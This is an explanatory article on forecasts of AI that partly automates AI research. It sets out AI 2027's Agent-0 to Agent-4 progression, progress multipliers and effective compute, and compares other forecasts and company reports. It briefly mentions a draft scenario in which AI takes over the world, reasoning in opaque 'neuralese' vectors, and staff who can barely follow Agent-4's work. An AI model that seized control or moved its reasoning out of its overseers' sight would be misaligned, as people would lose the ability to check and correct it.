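# AI systems that partly automate AI research: what forecasting scenarios assume and what the evidence shows

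## AI research as a loop of ideas, code and experiments

AI companies use their own systems to help build the next ones. Developers now routinely use AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate training data, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Several detailed forecasts of AI development include a stage with intermediate systems, which do much of the coding and experimental work at an AI company but cannot yet replace human researchers in all of their work.

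The main example is *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It runs from mid-2025 to 2030. The group's Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander reworked the prose. The group has since rebuilt its forecasting model and revised its dates more than once.

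In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain has AI that can do all its coding by March 2027. By the end of that year, its AI far surpasses the best people at every cognitive task. Whether that order of events is believable depends a good deal on what AI research consists of.

### The research loop

AI research repeats a cycle in which someone chooses an idea, writes the code to test it, runs the experiment and interprets the result, which informs the next idea. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, involves the whole cycle on a small scale. Entrants race to train a small language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) falls to 3.28.

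In May 2026 three students on a Yale course took the record, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) is one student's account of how they did it. Their first few dozen ideas failed, including new optimizers (the rule that adjusts the model's internal numbers after each training step), activations (simple functions inside the network) and schedules for the run. The idea that worked changed attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the words before it. Each attention layer contains several units, called heads. The students took a variant of attention, Exclusive Self-Attention, and gave each head its own number α to adjust it. The model learns α during training, and the function tanh(α) keeps the adjustment between −1 and 1. With this change in all the attention layers except one special type, the model learned more from each step, so the students could cut 30 steps from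 the run and still reach 3.28. This shortened the run by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds.

Writing the dial into the program, launching the runs and hunting for bugs is research engineering. Research taste is the skill needed at the start and end of the cycle, to know what to try after dozens of ideas have failed and to see that a slightly better model can allow a shorter run. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, make a similar distinction between "experiment implementation" and "experiment selection", which includes interpreting results. They expect AI to take over implementation first. Examples of code are plentiful and a computer can often check whether code works, but there is no quick test of whether a research direction was a good one.

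Implementation also took up most of researchers' time, at least until recently. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities to describe their work. Six stressed planning and hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that these took much less time than building and debugging, which stayed central even for people who managed others. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single technique, sparse attention. The sample is small, and AI wrote far less of the code at the time, so researchers probably divide their time differently now. Still, the interviews explain why forecasters saw automated coding as so valuable, since it targets the slowest part of the loop.

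Engineering and taste are harder to separate in practice than in definition. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an AI agent to try a method from a paper and being told that it had failed. The researcher would not know whether to drop the method or suspect a mistake in the agent's code. In a speedrun, timing the run settles such doubts, but much of the work at an AI company has no comparable test. The work also includes far more than the four steps suggest. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt by the research group Epoch AI to list it all, has more than sixty tasks in six categories. They include monitoring a large training run and restoring it when something breaks, and deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe.

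Researchers constantly decide what to scale up, because the main research loop contains smaller ones. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, a company uses most of its computing power for one big training run, and teams share the rest as experiment compute. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller warm-up runs in between to find bugs. Teams test ideas that work at one size in larger runs, and the best ideas are used in the big run.

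Andrej Karpathy, whose code was the starting point for the speedrun, had an AI agent do the researcher's work of testing ideas on a small language model. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster as a result. However, testing ideas on small models first can rule out methods that would help larger ones. Another of Owen's interviewees mentioned training methods that had never worked on small models but now work on large ones.

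### Compute and software

The speedrun's history isolates software progress, one of the two sources of AI progress. Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods, which give more capability from the same computing power. Karpathy's program took the equivalent of 45 minutes in early 2024. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) recounts how contributors cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. At 81.2 seconds, training is now about 33 times as fast as it was at the start, with the same type and number of chips and the same finish line. However, the contest covers one small model, and entrants tune their changes to that model and that target, so the result doesn't imply a 33-fold gain at an AI company.

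More compute is the other source. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, and companies raise it by buying more and better chips and running them for longer. Bengio and colleagues estimate that it has recently grown about fivefold a year. They also estimate that the computing for a single leading training run costs roughly $500 million, and that the next generation will likely cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. These costs are one reason to doubt that fivefold growth can continue for long.

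A company can put a better algorithm into its next training run almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore focus on software when they ask how quickly AI could improve itself.

Effective compute puts both sources on one scale. Take an older model and a newer, better one. How many times more compute would the older model's developers have needed to match the newer model with the algorithms of their own day? METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines the growth in effective compute as that factor, and allows the developers about three months to adapt to the extra compute. In METR's example the newer model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need only half as much compute for the same performance. Effective compute has then grown fourfold:

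growth in effective compute = growth in compute × growth in software efficiency = 2 × 2 = 4

In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project attributes "about half" of current AI progress to better algorithms. Published growth rates allow a rough check. Bengio and colleagues report that studies of language models suggest software efficiency grows about threefold a year. With compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold. Because the two factors multiply, their shares are calculated with logarithms, and software's share is log 3 / log 15, or about 41%. But the studies do not rule out any rate from twofold to sixfold a year, which would put software's share anywhere from 30% to 53%. For an even split, software efficiency would have to grow fivefold a year, as fast as compute. "About half" is therefore consistent with the evidence, but near the top of the range.

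Still, there is a reason to favour a higher estimate. METR notes that earlier work often judged models by how well they predict text, a measure that misses gains from newer training methods such as those behind reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. It is unclear what should replace that measure. For its own survey, METR resorted to an imaginary panel of experts who would compare two models' economic value. Some new methods also do things that the old ones might not have managed with any amount of compute. If so, the factor has no sensible value.

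The split between software and compute matters because AI that writes code and runs experiments speeds up software progress but, at least for a while, does not change the supply of chips. The progress multiplier in *AI 2027* measures only how many times faster software progress goes with AI help. If software and compute contribute equally to AI progress, and software progress doubles its pace while compute grows as before, overall AI progress is only one and a half times as fast.

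### Scenarios, models and forecasts

Growth rates alone do not determine when AI research will be automated. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, extrapolates growth in effective compute five years ahead, to the point at which AI research becomes automatic. But Epoch AI objects that estimating how much compute would match the world's best researchers takes guesswork, and the forecast date depends on that estimate.

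Scenario writers deal with such uncertainty by picking one course of events and describing it in detail. The detail gives critics something definite to disagree with, but it also makes the story as a whole very unlikely to come true. Lifland told Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the team tried to choose the answers it thought most likely on the big points, then filled in details it knew were improbable. He recalled putting the chance that an AI would have the exact goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

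Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have helped either, because it makes a story too uneventful. Lifland supposed that something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The best guess for each month is then that nothing extraordinary will happen, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a set of equations that turns assumptions into forecast dates. It starts from the trend in time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. It then adjusts that trend for growth in compute and for AI's contribution to its own development. The group can set only some of the model's numbers from data, so it chooses the others by judgement and runs the model many times with different values.

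A person's forecast of what will happen also allows for whatever the model may have wrong, so it can differ from the model's output. In December 2025 the model, with Lifland's settings, gave a median (the date by which the chance reaches 50%) of late 2030 for AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, mainly because he suspected unknown mistakes in the model and because it does not account for shortages of training data.

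He gave a 10% chance that such an AI would arrive by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. So 40% of the probability falls in the five years before the median, at about 8% a year, and the next 40% is spread over more than fifty years, at less than 1% a year. In a distribution this lopsided, the mode (the single most likely year) usually comes before the median, so a forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still think the AI will probably arrive later.

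In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to the foreword of its scenario *AI 2027*, saying that 2027 had been its "modal (most likely) year" at publication and that its medians had been "somewhat longer". The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the medians for artificial general intelligence, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

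Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the scenario began, but it moved later before publication. The story kept its 2027 date because that was still his modal year and, as a co-author admits in *Introducing AI 2027*, "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland gave Filan a similar explanation. The forecasts of dates came late in the project, and moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so those forecasts served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

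The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, later compared the old modal year with newer medians, which made the change in forecast look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence did move, from 2028 (as of April 2025) to December 2030 (as of January 2026).

A later date does not undermine the scenario's argument, which depends on what intermediate systems can do, why long tasks are hard for them, and how much they speed up AI progress.

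## What AI 2027 assigns to its systems, from Agent-0 to Agent-4

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain through five AI systems, Agent-0 to Agent-4, over nearly two years. The AI Futures Project gives each system different skills and weaknesses and, from Agent-1 onwards, a progress multiplier. Agent-3 has two rows in the table because its multiplier more than doubles in three months.

| System | Date in the story | Strengths | Weaknesses | Role of people | Progress multiplier |
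|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Late 2025 | Codes from short instructions | Unreliable, expensive | Give tasks and check results | Not stated |
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Broad knowledge, fast on well-specified coding problems | Long tasks, even simple ones | Divide work into small pieces | 1.5, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Close to the top experts at research engineering | Research taste, work in large groups | Manage teams of AIs | 3 |
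| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Superhuman coder | Research taste, large-scale coordination | Choose research directions, manage AIs | 4 |
| Agent-3 | June 2027 | Does most of the research | Some research taste and planning | Give high-level feedback | 10 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Better than any person at AI research | Short of experiment compute | Can barely follow the work | 50 |

The progress multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so an AI that doubles only coding speed gives a multiplier below 2.

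The multiplier is also a relative speed. Suppose human research halves the cost of training a GPT-4-level model every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but the group thinks it might halve only five to ten times before the possible improvements ran out. Lifland acknowledged in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the group's first forecasting model did not account for this. The model treated a multiplier of 2 as twice the earlier pace of progress, although later improvements are harder to find.

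Because the scenario is specific, readers can check whether its numbers fit together and whether real systems match them. For example, the AI Futures Project predicted that agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The multipliers are harder to check, since a company would have to know how much progress it would have made without AI.

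The group behind AI 2027 considers its forecast for 2025 and 2026 better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. In the scenario, the AIs' own research starts to change those trends in 2027, and over that year the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every person at every task. The group thinks this could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

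Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, admired the scenario but thought its events ran too smoothly. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), he compares it to a plan for a building project that assumes nothing will go wrong. He argues that wars, tariffs on chips and new laws can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* worried about the choice of date because, if the scenario writers' own median forecasts were right, people would dismiss the warning as false just before they needed it.

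### Agent-1, the scatterbrained employee

Agent-0, OpenBrain's newest public model in late 2025, took 10²⁷ calculations to train, 50 times as many as GPT-4. The AI Futures Project describes the agents of that year as working more like employees than earlier AI did. They take instructions through office chat programs and make substantial changes to code on their own, which sometimes saves hours or even days. They also bungle tasks, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month.

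In AI 2027, OpenBrain designs Agent-1 to speed up AI research. The company focuses on the skills this requires and can train the model on its own large stock of code. It keeps updating Agent-1 to fix gaps in its abilities. For instance, if Agent-1 is much better at Python than at obscure programming languages, OpenBrain generates practice data in the obscure ones.

Agent-1 has more factual knowledge than any person, is familiar with practically every programming language, and solves well-specified coding problems very quickly. But it does badly at long tasks, even simple ones such as beating a video game it has not played before. AI 2027 compares it to a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". A working day usually lasts eight hours, and a manager can usually divide that work into pieces small enough for Agent-1.

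In AI 2027, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's software progress 50% faster in early 2026, and by January 2027 its latest version can double the pace. Outside the company, a version that costs a tenth as much makes it harder for junior programmers to find work, while people who can manage and check teams of AIs earn a lot.

Some early readers doubted the 50% figure. One wrote in an online discussion that Agent-1 sounded only slightly better than the AI of April 2025, and asked what would make it so much more useful. The reader suspected that the important step was from unreliable agents to reliable ones, and that the story had skipped it.

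AI 2027 suggests that people can make up for Agent-1's weakness at long tasks by dividing the work into smaller ones. This would be hard for managers, because a multiplier of 1.5 means that research that used to take three weeks has to take two. Agent-1 must therefore save a third of the total time, even after counting the time people spend preparing the small tasks and checking the results.

Another reader, who was not an author, defended the idea in more detail. This reader expected that by April 2026 AI might manage tidy benchmark tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours, and messier tasks perhaps a half or a quarter as long. That would be enough to automate much of the coding and the routine running of experiments. Even so, the reader guessed that the speed-up would be about 25%.

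In the scenario's supplements, the AI Futures Project predicted that Agent-1 would score 1.3 on RE-Bench, a set of well-defined research engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster. The median person scores 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates that with a somewhat stronger system, scoring 1.5, software progress would be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. In its example, researchers become 50% more productive but software progress speeds up by only 15%, because experiments still need computing power.

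These figures are relative to 2024, while Agent-1's 50% is relative to having no AI. Jurkovic guessed that the AI of 2022 to 2024 already made software progress 3% to 30% faster. If so, Agent-1's speed-up relative to 2024 is between 15% and 46%. This is within the range that Lifland and Jurkovic gave, but they gave it for a system with a higher score than Agent-1's.

In December 2025 the forecasters reported a bug in their model that had exaggerated the effect of systems like Agent-1. In their example, where the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5 by the time coding is fully automated, the code gave 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. The bug had made the model's median date for full coding automation about nine months too early. The story's multipliers did not come directly from this model, so the bug doesn't show that they are wrong. Still, Lifland told AXRP that in the group's newer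 model AI speeds up research much less before it can do all the coding.

### Agent-2 and the research manager

Much of Agent-2's training targets long tasks, where Agent-1 was weak. OpenBrain pays people to record themselves solving such tasks. The AI Futures Project puts the cost at about $4 billion a year, enough for 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. OpenBrain also uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. These tasks include many video games, coding challenges and research problems.

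Agent-2's training never really ends. Each day, the current version generates new data by working on tasks, and OpenBrain uses the data to train the next day's version. AI 2027 describes this as close to "online learning", in which a model keeps learning while it is in use.

In AI 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering by January 2027, but its research taste is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. AI 2027 cites two papers as some evidence that AI could acquire research taste at all, one on an AI "co-scientist" and the other on AI-generated ideas for research on language models.

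In AI 2027, Agent-2 can write code nearly as well as the best engineer, and much faster, so a scientist gains little by writing it. But most of OpenBrain's scientists would get worse results if they let Agent-2 choose the experiments. Each researcher therefore becomes the manager of a team of AIs, deciding what they work on and leaving them to do it. People also have to coordinate the teams, because large organisations of Agent-2 copies do not work very well. With this arrangement, OpenBrain's software progress is three times as fast as it would be without AI.

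The reader who had doubted Agent-1's usefulness found Agent-1's skills believable, but not Agent-2's, and did not expect the training described in the scenario to produce near-expert engineering or even modest research taste. The disagreement is about how far practice on many separate tasks carries over to open-ended research. AI 2027 assumes that it carries over far enough to produce these skills, but this assumption is not evidence that it would.

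In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research instead of releasing it. From then on, people outside the company cannot test its best system. If real companies did the same, it would be harder to compare the later part of the scenario with real events.

### Two breakthroughs

In March 2027, thousands of Agent-2 copies help OpenBrain make two major advances, which it builds into Agent-3. One changes how the model reasons and remembers, and the other changes how it learns from its own work.

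A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running each step through a stack of layers. Later steps can look up some of the results of earlier ones, but only the token the model has just written can return from the upper layers to the lower ones. To reason at length, the model therefore has to write down its intermediate thoughts and read them again. The AI Futures Project compares this to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep taking notes.

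When a model reasons by writing notes to itself, each token holds little information. If the model chooses from about 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as a single number inside the model. Between its layers, the model passes vectors, which are lists of several thousand such numbers. A vector could carry more than 1,000 times as much information as a token. Agent-3 sends these vectors straight back to its early layers, a method AI 2027 calls neuralese. Its long-term memory also consists of vectors instead of written notes.

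Researchers at Meta published a version of the idea in 2024, but the AI Futures Project knew of no leading company that used it in its best models. One obstacle is that neuralese makes training less efficient. When a model trains on existing text, it can predict all the words at the same time, because the text before each word is known. With neuralese, each step needs the vector from the step before, so the model has to work through the text in order and the chips do less work at once. The group expected better techniques to make the method worthwhile by April 2027. It also said that the first AIs to automate research might still reason mostly in English, in which case the later parts of the story would be quite different.

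The other advance is iterated distillation and amplification. It begins with a model, M₀. In the amplification step, the company spends far more computing power on each problem. M₀ may think for longer, use tools or run as many copies at once, and the company keeps only the best answers. Together this makes an expensive system, Amp(M₀), that gives better answers than M₀ alone. In the distillation step, the company trains a new model, M₁, to reach the same answers quickly and cheaply. It then repeats both steps with the new model:

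M₀ → Amp(M₀) → M₁ → Amp(M₁) → M₂

The Go program AlphaGo learned in a similar way. It searched through possible continuations of a game to find better moves, then trained itself to find such moves with less searching.

The hard part of this method is deciding which answers are best. It already worked in Go, where one player wins, and on many problems in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. AI 2027 imagines that by 2027 models can also judge work that has no clear test, such as the quality of a finished product. Full automation of coding may depend on this ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that it is hard to get reliable data on whether code is clean and secure and does what the scientist in charge intended.

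### Agent-3, the superhuman coder

With these advances, Agent-3 becomes what the group calls a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland define this milestone by what a company could do with 5% of its computing power:

- The company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers.
- On average, each agent would complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's top coder.
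- The agents would have varied enough expertise to do the same, on average, for other top coders with different skills.

Coding tasks include implementing an experiment, but not thinking of it or deciding whether to run it first. The speed requirement applies to completing tasks, so the AI need not write or think 30 times as fast as a person. Lifland and Jurkovic use nearly the same definition, but count human research engineers instead of researchers. This lowers the number of agents required at a company where many researchers are not engineers.

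Lifland gave a simpler version on AXRP, in which a company has a superhuman coder if it would be just as happy with the AI as with 30 copies of each of its human coders, all working at 30 times their normal speed. This is slightly easier to reach, because the AI has to match the company's actual coders rather than its best one. The group now focuses on a weaker milestone, the automated coder, which only has to replace the human coders at their current number and speed.

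In the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the AI Futures Project equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast. By the definition, 50,000 agents would be enough for a company with about 1,700 researchers, which is reasonable for OpenBrain, since it had roughly 3,000 people a year earlier. These figures imply four copies of Agent-3 for each coder, but a footnote puts the average at about eight, which would give only 25,000 coders. The mismatch probably matters little to the plot, since even 25,000 would be far more coders than OpenBrain had before.

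Despite all this labour, software progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still take time and people still have to choose and interpret them. In their supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a superhuman coder a multiplier of 5, with wide uncertainty. In his essay for MIRI, Harms thought 4 was slightly too high. He also doubted the scenario's claim that coding would be "fully automated" by March 2027. He expected engineers to still write precise tests for what they wanted and review much of the code themselves.

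OpenBrain keeps its human engineers to manage the AI teams, and research taste remains hard to train. The supplements differ on how much taste the first superhuman coder would have. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that it would rank at the 25th percentile of the company's researchers, while Lifland and Jurkovic expect at least the 50th.

The first superhuman coder might even have as much research taste as the best human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that it will already be able to do all AI research at that level, or very nearly, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. They give a 55% chance that its training will have left out some of the necessary skills, which the company could then add with new training tasks. In the remaining 30%, further progress needs a scientific advance, such as a way for AI to learn from less data. In the 15% case,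 there would be no period in which AI did all the coding and people supplied the taste.

In the story, OpenBrain has such a period and uses it to train the missing skills. Earlier training tasks gave the model some chips and instructions for an experiment. The new ones give a thousand copies of Agent-3 a few hundred chips and a research challenge, and the copies have to make progress together. OpenBrain can produce these tasks quickly because building them is mostly coding.

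By June 2027 the multiplier has reached 10. OpenBrain spends 25% of its computing power on experiments and 6%, slightly more than the 5% in the definition, on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3. Most of its human staff can no longer contribute usefully. The best researchers still can, but when they propose an idea, they often learn that the AIs tested it in depth three weeks earlier and found it unpromising.

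Even so, the AI Futures Project estimates that research would slow by half if the handful of human researchers with good taste left, because the AIs alone would have a multiplier of about 5. With those researchers still working and compute growing at its usual rate, overall AI progress is about five times as fast as normal.

### Agent-4 and the end of the intermediate stage

The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland keep the earlier definition's conditions on cost, numbers, speed and variety but apply them to all of a researcher's work. The AI must do the work of the company's best researcher, including choosing experiments and interpreting results, 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many agents as there are human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland give this milestone a multiplier of 25. OpenBrain reaches both in August 2027, and Agent-4 follows in September.

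Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3. OpenBrain then trains it much further, with new learning methods that get more out of the same data. Large groups of copies practise running whole research organisations, mostly in simulation. The AI Futures Project estimates that Agent-4 needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to do comparable work, far less than earlier systems needed.

In AI 2027, a single copy of Agent-4 running at human speed is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times the speed of human thought, roughly equivalent to 15 million researchers working at a normal pace. They make algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster, because OpenBrain doesn't have enough computing power to run all the experiments they could design.

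OpenBrain's employees can barely follow what Agent-4 is doing. *AI 2027* compares them to a board of directors, who hear about the work but do not take part in it. The scenario's intermediate stage ends at this point, about a year and a half after Agent-1 began to help with the company's research.

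## What other scenarios assign to systems at this stage

Forecasters described intermediate systems well before *AI 2027*, and AI companies now describe their own. In most of these accounts, AI takes over the coding before it can choose what to research. They differ on how much faster research goes in the meantime and how long people stay in charge of it.

### Forecasts from 2021 to 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo's first long scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021), barely mentions AI research. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT, as an imaginary history of each year from 2022 to 2026. By 2025 the leading systems are what he called bureaucracies (now called agent frameworks), in which several AI components divide up a job and pass work to each other. By 2026 they work as paid assistants on serious tasks, but they have few useful ideas of their own. When an AI in the story comes up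 with a good idea for AI safety research, it is probably luck.

Kokotajlo gave no figure for how much these systems speed up research. The closest he came was to write that AI helps to design chips from 2024, with a "small but growing" effect. He also expected software progress that was slow by later standards. In his scenario, training a very large model in 2025 takes a tenth of the compute it took in 2020, a gain of about 1.6-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a rate of threefold a year for recent years, which would produce a gain of about 240-fold over five years.

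"What 2026 Looks Like" stops in 2026, just before AI research begins to accelerate rapidly. Kokotajlo later said in a comment that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft of 2027. He challenged readers to name any ability needed to speed up AI research that his 2026 systems lacked even in weak form. He therefore thought a good general assistant was already close to being a useful researcher.

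Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that his earlier essay had predicted the main steps from text predictors to agents and roughly when they would come. But he had expected companies to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, and companies used mathematics, coding and web research instead. That training probably made the agents of 2025 more useful to AI researchers than the ones in his story, since coding is a large part of the researchers' work.

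In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quantified this stage as the time AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, weighting each task by its economic value. A task counts once AI could readily do it, even if most companies still pay people for the work.

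In Davidson's model, AI that can do more of the tasks in software and chip research adds to the research effort. This leads to better algorithms and chips, which raise effective compute and so let AI do still more tasks. His best guess was that training an AI able to do every task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as recent estimates suggest, a 10,000-fold increase takes 3.4 years even without any help from AI (log 10,000 / log 15). Davidson's median, which used his own growth rates and included AI's help, was about three years. With his preferred settings, the model's date for AI that can do every task was about 2040.

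The percentage of AI research that a system automates doesn't show which tasks people still do. An AI that does half of the work might do all the coding, which would leave researchers free to think about ideas. Or it might do half of every task, which would keep researchers busy finishing them.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner anticipated a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company could take on much like a new employee. It would join the office chat, use the same software as everyone else and work on a project by itself for weeks. He expected earlier, less independent systems to have a limited effect on the economy, because companies would have to rearrange their work to use them, and the drop-in worker might already be on sale by the time they had done so.

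Aschenbrenner considered AI research the most important job for AI to automate. He argued that once AI could do all of it, companies could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, a progress multiplier of at least 10. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a decade of progress would make algorithms about 100,000 times as efficient.

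He also considered a scenario in which a few tasks prove hard to automate. In 2026 or 2027, an automated engineer with blind spots makes the work 1.5 to 2 times as fast. About a year later, automated researchers do more than 90% of the work, people do the rest, and progress is at least three times as fast. The multiplier passes 10 in 2028 or 2029. *AI 2027* has nearly the same sequence of multipliers but reaches 10 by June 2027. This similarity is weak support for the numbers, because both scenarios rest largely on their writers' judgement and the two groups knew the same people and arguments.

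### What OpenAI and Anthropic describe

By 2026 the companies were describing intermediate systems of their own. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a deadline of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first deadline. It defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

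The phrase "under human direction" makes the goal easier to reach, because an intern that needs help can still meet the definition. In the six months before the announcement, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intern that needs this much help can still be useful, but the researcher may have to step in during a task of "a few days".

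OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. eWeek pointed out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The total includes time agents spend pursuing bad ideas, such as in an overnight run. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than such figures, because other parts of research become bottlenecks.

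OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of research work. In January 2026 most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were producing more of every type, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This fits the expected order, in which coding comes first and judgement later. However, share of output is a crude measure, because a decision to cancel a project takes far fewer words than the project's code.

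OpenAI has said less about what its March 2028 system must do. It describes an "automated AI researcher" that works under human supervision and advances both deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It gives no test for this and no progress multiplier. A company could therefore reach the goal while people still choose the main research directions, or might reach it only after people have stopped choosing them.

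Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a similar division of work. Anthropic's model Claude can find its own way to solve a loosely described engineering problem and can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person. It is much weaker at choosing goals, and people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end.

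Favaro and Clark consider the objection that this remaining work is the part that matters. They reply that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which they say Claude does well. They therefore expect research to speed up even if Claude never acquires good research taste, because each person can direct far more work.

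They then sketch three futures. In one, progress stalls. More data and compute may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case further progress would require a new idea to replace the transformer. Chips or electricity could also run short. Even then, they expect today's systems to change the economy, with a company of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000. They consider a stall unlikely because none of the abilities they can measure has levelled off yet.

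In another scenario, the gains compound while people continue to set directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading into this future, which is the closest of the scenarios to a lasting intermediate stage. Anthropic has already met one of the bottlenecks, because Claude now produces more code for its engineers than people can keep up with reviewing.

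In the last scenario, AI systems design and build their own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The pace depends on the supply of compute and on how quickly the AIs find more efficient methods. Most human work shifts to overseeing and checking what the AIs do. Favaro and Clark call this scenario plausible but give no date for it. In *Automating AI Research*, which he wrote for himself a little earlier, Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

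None of these futures includes a progress multiplier, and company size is not a substitute for one. A company that does 100 times as much work may speed up its research by much less because it lacks the compute to run all the experiments, as with OpenBrain and Agent-4.

### The case for gradual change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that automated research leads to a sudden break. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption by people and organisations. They argue that each has its own speed limits, so faster progress in methods does not bring equally fast change in the world.

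Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they think the share of automated work will more likely keep rising gradually than reach a moment when self-improvement begins. They do not rule out that AI could greatly speed up research on methods. In the future they describe, people spend more and more of their working time specifying what AI should do, monitoring it and keeping it under control. OpenBrain's staff do the same work in early 2027, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's future it lasts and spreads through the economy.

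The number of AI papers has grown very quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that ideas have improved at the same pace. Researchers crowd around popular approaches, as they did in the decades when most neglected neural networks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of citations across many fields, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If this applies to AI research, a company could run a hundred times as many experiments and mostly get variations on what it already does.

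Favaro and Clark also think that major new ideas are rare, but draw the opposite conclusion. The evidence so far supports them on one point, since small improvements have made language models much more efficient every year, even though the transformer has remained dominant since soon after its publication in 2017. It doesn't show whether small improvements can also produce an AI with good research judgement. If that takes another idea as important as the transformer, this stage could last for many years, even with excellent automated engineers.

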